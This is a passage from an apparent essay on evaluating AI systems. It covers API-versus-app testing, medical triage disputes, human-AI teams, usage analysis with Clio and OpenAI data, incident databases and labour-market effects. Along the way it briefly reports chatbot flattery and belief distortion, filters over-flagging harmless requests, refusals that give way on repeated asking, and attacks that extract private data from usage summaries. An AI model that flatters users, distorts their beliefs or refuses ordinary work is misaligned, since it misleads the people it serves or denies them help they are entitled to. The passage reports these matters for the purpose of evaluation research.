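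The test did not include a conversation either. About 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a question, but the test ended before anyone could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can get answers to its questions before evaluators score its advice.

The exam format doesn't always make chatbots look too relaxed, so evaluators can't correct for it by assuming a bias in that direction. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) also made chatbots pick a letter, but the chatbots under-triaged only 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, and 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency.

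The replication does not address one of the most worrying findings. When a 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health showed a banner linking to a crisis line in all 16 versions of the message, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood results. The banner is part of the product, so tests of the underlying models could neither reproduce this failure nor rule it out.

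### Testing the API when people use the app

Most testers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests automatically. The public mostly uses an app or website, which includes everything the company has built around the model. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (August 2026), Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues measured how much this difference matters for ChatGPT. They sent 401 questions from the benchmarks SafetyBench and BBQ (which tests for social bias) to GPT-5.3 Instant by both routes. On each route, they asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, which gave 4,812 answers in total.

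| Correct answers | API, no search | Website, no search | API, search | Website, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

A tester who used only the API would conclude that web search lowers accuracy on SafetyBench by about eight points, but on the website the drop was 1.5 points. The gaps between the API and the website are small enough on BBQ to be due to chance, but probably not on SafetyBench.

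Some of the disagreement between the API and the website is random. On BBQ without search, two answers to the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time when both came from the API, 10% when both came from the website, and 13% when one came from each. The difference in route therefore added three or four percentage points. With search on, the website gave inconsistent answers to 21% of the BBQ questions over three attempts, so a test that asks each question once can be misleading even when it uses the right route.

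The sources differed much more than the answers. Of all the web pages that the two routes cited for a question, only about 4% were cited by both. Someone using the API to check whether ChatGPT relies on trustworthy websites would mostly be checking pages that its users don't see.

The model declined to answer only six times, on four questions, and it answered each of those questions on at least one other attempt. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if people can get past it by asking again. Six refusals on questions about bias are weak evidence for how ChatGPT treats dangerous requests, but repeated asking is a real concern. If a model refuses two times out of three, someone who asks three times has about a 70% chance of getting an answer (1 − (2/3)³).

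The audit probably understates the difference for many regular users, because the team used the website without logging in. Logged-in users may have memory of past conversations turned on, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse.

The triage dispute has the same difficulty. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement lists GPT-5 mini as the model behind ChatGPT Health, while the replication used other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the 60 cases in their basic version, ChatGPT Health was right 80.0% of the time and the replication's six models were right 81.8% of the time, so the choice of model may not have mattered much for overall accuracy.

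### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI

A test of the AI alone can also be a poor guide when a person makes the final decision with its help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of people alone and AI alone.

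One team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI would have scored 73% on a benchmark of either task, but people using it scored four points lower than that on the reviews and 17 points higher on the birds.

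The wider data follow the same pattern. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, but they did not test this. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no detectable difference.

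Combinations showed a loss on decisions, where people chose among fixed options, but a gain of 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing. Only about 10% of the results came from creative tasks, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, which might work better than letting both attempt all of it.

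The average loss may be slightly exaggerated. In a small experiment, whichever scores higher alone, the people or the AI, may have done so partly by luck, so the combination is compared with a score that is a little too high. The experiments predate most of today's chatbots. If AI now outperforms people at more tasks, the pattern suggests that adding a person will lower accuracy more often than in 2023.

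There are still reasons to keep people involved. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of clinicians and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because their different mistakes cancelled out. Combining separate opinions is easier than asking one doctor to judge when to trust a machine. Keeping a person in charge also has benefits that average accuracy doesn't measure, such as having someone to hold responsible.

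### Deciding which result to trust

Faced with two conflicting results, evaluators can work through these steps before taking a side:

1. **Name the outcome that the decision depends on.** OpenAI needed to know whether the GPT-4o update was good for users, and its A/B test measured whether they liked it. If neither test measured the right outcome, they need a third.
2. **Check that both tests used the same system.** The model version, interface, search setting and language should match the product. If they don't, repeat the cheaper test on the product itself.
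3. **Compare the gap with ordinary variation.** Ask each question several times, and count separate cases instead of answers. Sixteen nearly identical versions of one asthma case are closer to one case than to sixteen.
4. **Change one feature of the test at a time.** Then read the answers whose scores changed. In the triage dispute, this revealed that same-day advice with a condition attached was counting as a failure.

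If the results still conflict, which to trust depends on the decision being made. For a chatbot that patients will use, a trial comparing the actual product with whatever patients would otherwise use should outweigh a good benchmark score. For misuse, potential capability should count most, and a laboratory trial with beginners does not set an upper limit on what a trained biologist could do with the model. An employer deciding whether staff should have the final say over an AI needs results for the staff alone, the AI alone and the two together.

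A company can make some decisions from the model's behaviour alone. For example, eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed opinions, but a company can still forbid it because it is deceptive. When a company can't reverse a decision, such as publishing a model's parameters, it should act on the more alarming result until someone has explained that result.

By these steps, 51.6% is not a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. The asthma result is harder to dismiss. When the patient gave only symptoms, without measurements, the replication's models recommended the emergency department in at most a third of their answers, whatever the format, and ChatGPT Health did so in one of 16. But doctors disagree about the right answer. The three who set the original standard judged the case an emergency, and the one who checked the replication's scoring did not. Asking a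 few dozen emergency doctors to judge the case would be much cheaper than a trial, and OpenAI would then know whether ChatGPT Health has a fault to fix.

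## What real usage reveals after release

How often ChatGPT Health misses an emergency depends on which emergencies people ask it about, so the rate can be found only from records of real use, not from tests written in advance. Once a product is released, its maker accumulates millions of conversations, and journalists and courts begin to hear about cases that went badly.

### How Clio turns conversations into counts

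Companies have good reasons not to let staff read users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers, some of what they write would distress a reader, and there is far too much for staff to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's alternative, in which a language model reads the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of groups of them.

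Suppose a woman asks Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, how to contest a parking fine her father got in a village she names. Clio would process her conversation like this:

1. **Summarise.** A model notes the topic, "contesting a parking fine", and leaves out the father and the village. Software also records simple facts, such as the number of turns.
2. **Group.** Clio converts each topic into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups neighbouring topics, so her conversation joins others about fines.
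3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Describe.** A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. **Audit.** A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose description still contains private information. This includes details that could identify a 15-person business.
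6. **Sort and count.** Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow ones, and analysts can see how large each group is.

To test the method, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy is probably lower on real conversations, which wander more. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, no private information remained in the final groups. This does not guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes ways to extract private information from Clio's output.

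Usage analysis doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand what to look for, which is its main advantage over a benchmark. Clio once found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the company investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. For safety work like this, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

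Clio also showed where Anthropic's safety filters made mistakes on real traffic. They wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

But grouping hides rare events. Suppose a group must contain at least 50 conversations to be reported, and analysts sample a million. A dangerous pattern that occurs once in 25,000 conversations would appear 40 times in the sample and be left out of the results, even though it would occur 4,000 times in 100 million conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that something isn't happening.

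### Who uses chatbots, and for what

OpenAI counts messages in fixed categories instead of letting groups emerge. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which the company updated on 26 October, covers personal ChatGPT accounts and leaves out business ones. A language model classifies a million messages a month from adults, and OpenAI adds random noise to the totals so that it is hard to infer anything about a particular message. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the files:

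| Share of personal ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

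Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and questions about health and fitness, has been the largest category since March 2025.

ChatGPT has many more users than in 2024, so people may well send it more messages about work than they did then, even though those messages make up a smaller share of the total. Some of the drop in programming's share may also come from people moving to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the data exclude.

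Comparing editions of OpenAI's usage data is risky too. Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI enlarged its sample and restated the earlier months. OpenAI's 2025 paper put non-work use above 70% by June 2025, while the new series puts it at 67.8% in September 2026. Comparing those two figures suggests that non-work use fell, but within the new series it rose from 48.4%.

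In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that people most often got explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%) from Claude's chat and office products. About 35% of these conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support, medical information and investment advice. Requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. An evaluator who sampled conversations only during office hours would therefore underestimate how often people bring personal troubles to the chatbot.

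The Index also shows that people supervise the same AI differently in different products. Someone writing a blog post or article in the chat and office products typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the typical user gave a single instruction. Claude had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code, even when Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model. Findings about how well people catch Claude's mistakes in one product may therefore not hold in the other.

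Neither company's figures describe AI users in general. Computing and mathematical workers made up about 30% of respondents to a survey Anthropic ran alongside the Index, roughly in line with their share of Claude usage, but they hold only 4% of American jobs.

### How usage changes a risk estimate

The expected number of harmful uses is the number of uses multiplied by the chance that each one does harm. Tests before release estimate that chance, but the developer has to guess how many uses there will be.

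A small share of use can still amount to a large number of messages. According to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations involved relationships, feelings or personal reflection, and called this use "fairly small". TechSpot put total traffic at around 29,000 messages a second, or 2.5 billion a day. If the same share applies to messages, people were sending about 48 million a day on these subjects. A developer that had guessed a share of 0.1% before release would have underestimated the harm from bad personal advice by a factor of 19, even if its tests had measured the quality of the advice perfectly.

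The 48 million messages could come from 48 million people sending one each or from a million people sending 48 each. The second possibility is more worrying because, in the OpenAI and MIT trial, the people who chose to use the chatbot most did worse, although the trial could not show that heavy use was the cause.

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has a million users, 10,000 of whom use it for hours a day. If 5% of these heavy users and 0.05% of the other 990,000 become dependent on it, that is 500 heavy users and 495 others. The overall rate is about 0.1%, which a company might find tolerable, but half of the cases come from 1% of the users. A remedy for heavy users, such as reminders to take a break, could therefore do much more good than the average suggests. To see this pattern, the company has to count people rather than messages and group them by how much they use the product.

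Harm can also concentrate in certain subjects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones.

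The mix of uses therefore affects the risk. Suppose a severe problem occurs in 1 of every 10,000 work messages and 10 of every 10,000 others. With OpenAI's message shares for July 2024, the average is 5.4 per 10,000 (0.516 × 1 + 0.484 × 10). With the shares for September 2026, it is 7.1. The risk per message would have risen by about a third with no change in the model or its benchmark scores.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. A few users, though, had sent messages Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, with phrases like "it wasn't me". Users also gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual, so ratings are a poor safety signal here, as they were for OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. In conversations that users had rated, the worrying patterns became more common between late 2024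 and late 2025. Changes in the models or in who leaves ratings could explain this.

### What incident reports catch

Some harms never appear in a conversation. Incident databases collect them from published reports, mostly news articles. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how the AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where incident reporting helped make flying much safer. The database's editors accept reports of alleged harms and near misses involving AI. An OECD monitor uses clusters of news articles about the same event, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

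*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children from these two sources and a third database. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, so a study of its users would have missed them. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The detector made an ordinary mistake, which did so much damage because nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded.

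Across the collection, harm occurred most often alongside misuse, weak governance and unsuitable settings, and less often alongside defects in the model. This is only weak support for looking beyond the model. Two people who coded the same incidents had an agreement score of just 0.67 on the type of failure, where 1 is perfect, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. News coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events, so it is likely to miss slower harms such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot.

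### Why incidents do not give a rate

AI incident databases don't record how often people use each product, so researchers can't use them alone to calculate an incident rate, as aviation investigators do by dividing accidents by flights. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company except Alphabet in its sample of firms that file with the US securities regulator. That could mean OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous, or just that an enormous number of people use them.

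Suppose one company has 100 reported incidents and a billion users, and another has 10 incidents and 20 million users. The second company has a tenth as many incidents but five times as many per user (0.5 per million compared with 0.1).

The number of users would still not be enough to work out true incident rates, because the press covers some companies' failures more than others'. *Whose Risks Count?* acknowledges that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. If journalists report one in 10 of the first company's incidents and one in 100 of the second's, reported rates of 0.1 and 0.5 per million users correspond to true rates of 1 and 50. A rise in reported incidents over time could come from more harm, more use or more reporters on the subject.

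Incident reports are most useful for showing that a harm can happen and for choosing what to test next. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that so many harms go unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm.

Incident reports could be fuller if developers shared their records and users reported problems themselves. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect detailed records of their own incidents, but outsiders can't learn from records a company keeps to itself. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling reports from users to look for patterns. This could reveal harms too ordinary for a news story, though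 people who don't realise a chatbot misled them won't report it.

### What usage records leave out

In the Oxford medical trial, many participants did not name the right condition even when it had come up in their conversation with the chatbot. An analyst with only the transcripts would have judged GPT-4o to be nearly twice as useful as it was. Usage records have this problem whenever harm or benefit depends on what people do after they close the app.

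People who dislike a product also tend to be missing from its data. OpenAI's usage figures exclude anyone who has deleted their account or refused to let the company train on their messages. Suppose a chatbot harms 100 of 1,000 users, and 60 of those 100 delete their accounts. The remaining data would show 40 harmed users out of 940, or 4.3% instead of 10%. The more harm a product does, the larger this error is likely to be. Anthropic's survey has a milder version of this problem because the analysis excludes people with fewer than five recent sessions, some of whom may have stopped using Claude because it didn't help them.

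### What outside researchers can get

Only the provider holds the full records, so outsiders depend on what it publishes or what users share. OpenAI now publishes more aggregate data than it used to. Its Signals releases sample a million messages a month, up from 100,000 in the first release, and *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) sets out an open licence that lets anyone reuse the data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) adds figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries.

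But OpenAI chose the categories to study the economy. Its classifier has a label for relationships and personal reflection, which the company merges with greetings, games and role play before publishing, so researchers can't tell from the published topics whether the 1.9% has grown since 2025. OpenAI also puts health questions in the same category as tutoring.

Other researchers ask users for their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which allowed a closer look at the broad categories used in company reports. Its estimates describe the donors, not their countries, and many donors do gig work, which affects their work-related use. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people were paid to share through a data company. People who share their histories can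 withhold the conversations that embarrass them most, which may be the ones a safety researcher most needs.

A third source is WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reused for a national study. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, they found many requests for image-generation prompts, which were not among the main uses of Claude. Public collections are good for developing methods, but a risk estimate based on one could be badly wrong for a different product.

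None of these routes lets an outsider draw a random sample of a company's conversations and check them for harm. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed independent evaluators, who might be able to do this if the companies extend their access from models to usage records. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a US bill from July 2026 whose full title mentions independent evaluation, but Congress had not passed it by early December. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that working with companies is necessary but should build outsiders' own capacity to evaluate AI, not replace it.

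Anthropic's survey suggests a practical compromise. The company linked about 9,700 people's answers to samples of their Claude sessions, using methods meant to protect their privacy. It could do the same to study safety. For example, it could ask people a few weeks after a medical conversation whether they had seen a doctor, then compare their answers with Claude's advice. Outside researchers could write the questions and receive only totals. They would also need the company to contact people who have stopped using Claude, while it can still reach them.

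## Measuring effects that appear only at the scale of society

A company that followed up with every user would still miss its product's effects on people who never use it, and effects that appear only when many people use it at once. Researchers can't find these effects by measuring what AI does for one person and multiplying by the number of users.

### Why individual results do not add up

Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and one of them uses a chatbot that raises her chance of getting a job from 10% to 20%. A trial that gave the chatbot to a few applicants would measure this gain correctly. Multiplying the gain by 100 applicants would give 10 extra hires, but there are still only 10 jobs, so if everyone uses the chatbot, each person's chance is 10% again. The first user's gain lowered the other applicants' chances, and economists call such effects on other people spillovers.

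Institutions also adapt. If every application letter becomes excellent, employers may ignore them and rely on personal recommendations, which hurts people without connections. Sometimes individual gains run into a shared limit. A laboratory that can run 20 experiments a year will still run 20 if AI doubles its supply of ideas. In the survey of 637 scientists that Hall reported on, about 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted to later stages such as physical experiments, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

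A third problem arises when everyone uses the same few models. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good candidates. If their mistakes are independent, almost no good candidate is rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same screening program, one good candidate in ten is rejected by all of them. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so testing the employers one at a time would not reveal the difference.

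### Better stories, less variety

In the clearest experiment on this problem, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories from 1 to 9 without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

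To measure sameness, the researchers converted each story into an embedding and calculated how close it was to the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change compared with writers working alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suitable and publishable) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the rest of the group | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

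The similarity gains are small in points, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among writers working alone, which was only 8.1 points. Stories written with GPT-4's ideas were also about 5% closer to those ideas than the other writers' stories were. Writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained most from the ideas, while those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

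Each reader judged one story at a time, so averaging their 3,519 evaluations would show only that the stories had improved. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a reason to use AI but the stories as a whole become less varied if every writer does.

Whether the narrowing matters depends on what people want the collection for. Someone who needs one good story is better off, but someone looking for a breakthrough may not be. If 100 people each submit a different idea with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If AI doubles each idea's chance of success to 2% but the 100 people converge on ten ideas, the chance is only 18% (1 − 0.98^10).

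The experiment may exaggerate how similar ordinary AI-assisted writing is, because GPT-4 received the same prompt for every request on a given topic and writers could not ask for changes. It may also understate the similarity, because writers could not copy and paste the AI's text. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six other experiments, with 1,017 participants, and also found that working with AI reduced the variety of ideas, by 0.86 standard deviations (interval 0.40 to 1.33), or 0.66 without the most extreme result. The exact size is uncertain because the six experiments come from only four studies. The loss may be avoidable, since *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving the AI varied personas can reduce it.

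### Comparing early and late adopters

Researchers can compare firms, workers or regions that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late or not at all. They measure the change in each group and subtract one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. If pay rises 6% among adopters and 4% among non-adopters, the estimated effect of AI on pay is two percentage points.

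The estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which is often doubtful. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a study in which employment at firms that bought business AI tools grew by 10% over the next two years. AI may have helped these firms grow, or firms that were already growing may have had more money to spend on AI.

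Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danes in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the earnings and hours of workers who had adopted chatbots had changed no differently from those of non-adopters, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Work itself had changed more, with about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools taking on new tasks, such as checking AI output.

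Young workers' employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as it had in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms buy a chatbot and stop hiring juniors. It does not rule out an effect on the whole labor market, because comparing the two groups of workplaces removes anything that affects both equally. A firm without AI may postpone hiring because it expects to adopt AI soon, or cut staff because a competitor with AI has taken its customers. Chatbot use also overlapped between the groups, since about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where the employer neither encouraged nor supplied one.

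Spillovers can exaggerate an effect as well as hide it. If adopters grow by 5% only by taking business from rivals of the same total size, the rivals shrink by 5%. The method then gives an estimated gain of 10 percentage points, although total employment has not changed.

A firm can make the comparison cleaner by giving the AI to some staff before others. SIEPR describes a large call centre that did this with an AI assistant, which raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices and less-skilled staff. But the study can't show how many people call centres will employ, which depends on whether companies use the savings to offer more support or to cut staff.

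### Tracking exposed occupations

Researchers can also track employment in the occupations whose tasks AI does best, without knowing which firms use it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from the American company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

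Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more left. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

If AI caused the employment gap, the gap should have opened after firms began using AI and be widest where AI replaces human work. Employment did fall where people mostly use AI to do tasks outright, and it held steady or rose where they mostly use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that the gap persists when they exclude technology firms or adjust for remote work and interest rates. But it shrinks when they adjust for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. They present their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

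The fall in hiring in AI-exposed occupations has several possible explanations besides AI. Two papers cited by SIEPR found that it began after the US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work makes it harder to train juniors. SIEPR adds that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues included more controls, the decline was not notable until 2024. AI was much more capable by then, so it is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

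*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) mentions another possibility, that a general hiring slowdown hits the youngest age group hardest even if nobody targets juniors. Suppose a firm has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, and 25 of them turn 26 each year. It needs 25 recruits a year to keep the group at 100. If it cuts all hiring by 40%, it hires 15 and the group shrinks to 90, while its older staff mostly stay. Comparing exposed with less-exposed occupations removes this effect only if hiring slowed equally in both.

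Readers may also mistake the 19% for a count of lost jobs. If 100 young people worked in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and 10 moved from the first group to the second, the exposed occupations would have 90 and the others 110. That is a gap of 18%, although everyone would still have a job. The 19% probably reflects both movement between occupations and lower overall employment, since employment of this age group across the whole sample fell by about 2%.

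This may be why studies find so little effect of AI on unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a US government household survey to examine June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026. According to SIEPR, unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment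 in October.

Comparing employment with a past trend gives a more alarming number. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report which found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. The report says that interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may explain part of the gap. The result also depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the shortfall would be only about 0.4 million.

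The researchers disagree more about the cause than about the facts. Hiring of young Americans into jobs exposed to AI has fallen, and total employment has not collapsed. The Danish data end in December 2024, so they can't show whether AI is why the American gap has widened since then. I think AI probably explains some of the recent decline, but none of these studies shows how much.

### Call centres

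Call centres offer a narrower test because answering customers is close to what chatbots do. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show headcount lower than a year earlier.

In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT's launch. Since then they have stalled or declined while other white-collar work has kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation. Other causes specific to call centres remain possible, such as customers switching to self-service apps, and operators like TP combine AI with ordinary cost-cutting.

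A job count for one country can be misleading. Emma Harrington, an economist quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that AI makes it easier to trade labour between countries by lowering language barriers. An early translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. AI could therefore add call-centre jobs in one country while reducing the worldwide total.

### Changes in public information

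When people ask a chatbot instead of posting their questions publicly, they contribute less to shared sources, so researchers can look for AI's effects in those contributions. Weidinger and colleagues cite work by del Rio-Chanona and others on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on the site fell by about a quarter relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful.

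The relative fall counts as ChatGPT's effect if posting on the sites would otherwise have followed similar trends. Changes in Stack Overflow's own rules, or events in Russia and China, could also have made those trends diverge. A fall in posts also doesn't prove that programmers were worse off, since each may have got a faster answer in private. But the next person with the same problem can't find that answer, and neither can a company collecting text to train a new model.

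Scientific papers are another public record. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes Hao and others' analysis of 67.9 million papers from 1980 to 2024. Scientists who used AI published more, as SIEPR also notes, but AI use was associated with a narrower range of topics and less engagement between scientists. Most of the period predates chatbots, so much of the AI was older machine learning. AI may have narrowed the topics, or attracted scientists who already worked where data were plentiful.

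### Simulation

Researchers can't observe the same society both with and without AI, but they can simulate both. They write rules for how people or firms behave, run the model under each condition, and treat the difference in results as AI's effect. Anything they leave out of the rules could make that estimate wrong.

Suppose the ten employers' shared screening program wrongly rejects only 5% of good candidates, half the error rate of human recruiters. Each employer makes fewer of these errors by switching to it, but one good candidate in 20 is now rejected by all ten. If one employer keeps its own recruiters, who wrongly reject 10%, the share rejected by all ten falls to 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10). Kleinberg and Raghavan, whom Weidinger and colleagues cite on such "algorithmic monocultures", proved the related result that a shared algorithm can make employers' decisions worse overall even if it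 is more accurate for any one of them.

In my figures, I assumed that recruiters make independent mistakes, but real recruiters share prejudices, so some good candidates are rejected everywhere even when no program is involved. Simulations are more trustworthy when their rules come from measured behaviour. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses large-scale studies to build models that predict how the variety of AI-assisted work will change under different designs.

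Researchers can also simulate a society, with language models playing the people. In the Oxford medical trial, simulated patients behaved much more alike than real ones, so a simulated society could look too uniform even before anyone in it used AI.

### What forecasts can tell before release

Before release, evaluators can measure effects that depend only on the model and a modest number of people. They could repeat Doshi and Hauser's experiment with an unreleased model in a few weeks, and they can use persuasion trials to measure the effect of one conversation. But they can't measure how many people will adopt the model, how employers will reorganise work around it, or what rivals will release next month. Usage reports provide data on adoption, but only after release.

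The remaining effects have to be forecast. One kind of forecast rates how much of each job AI could do, and the payroll data now allow a partial check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in the occupations where, according to ratings by Eloundou and others, AI could do more of the work. But no one could have predicted from the ratings alone that experienced workers in the same jobs would be largely unaffected.

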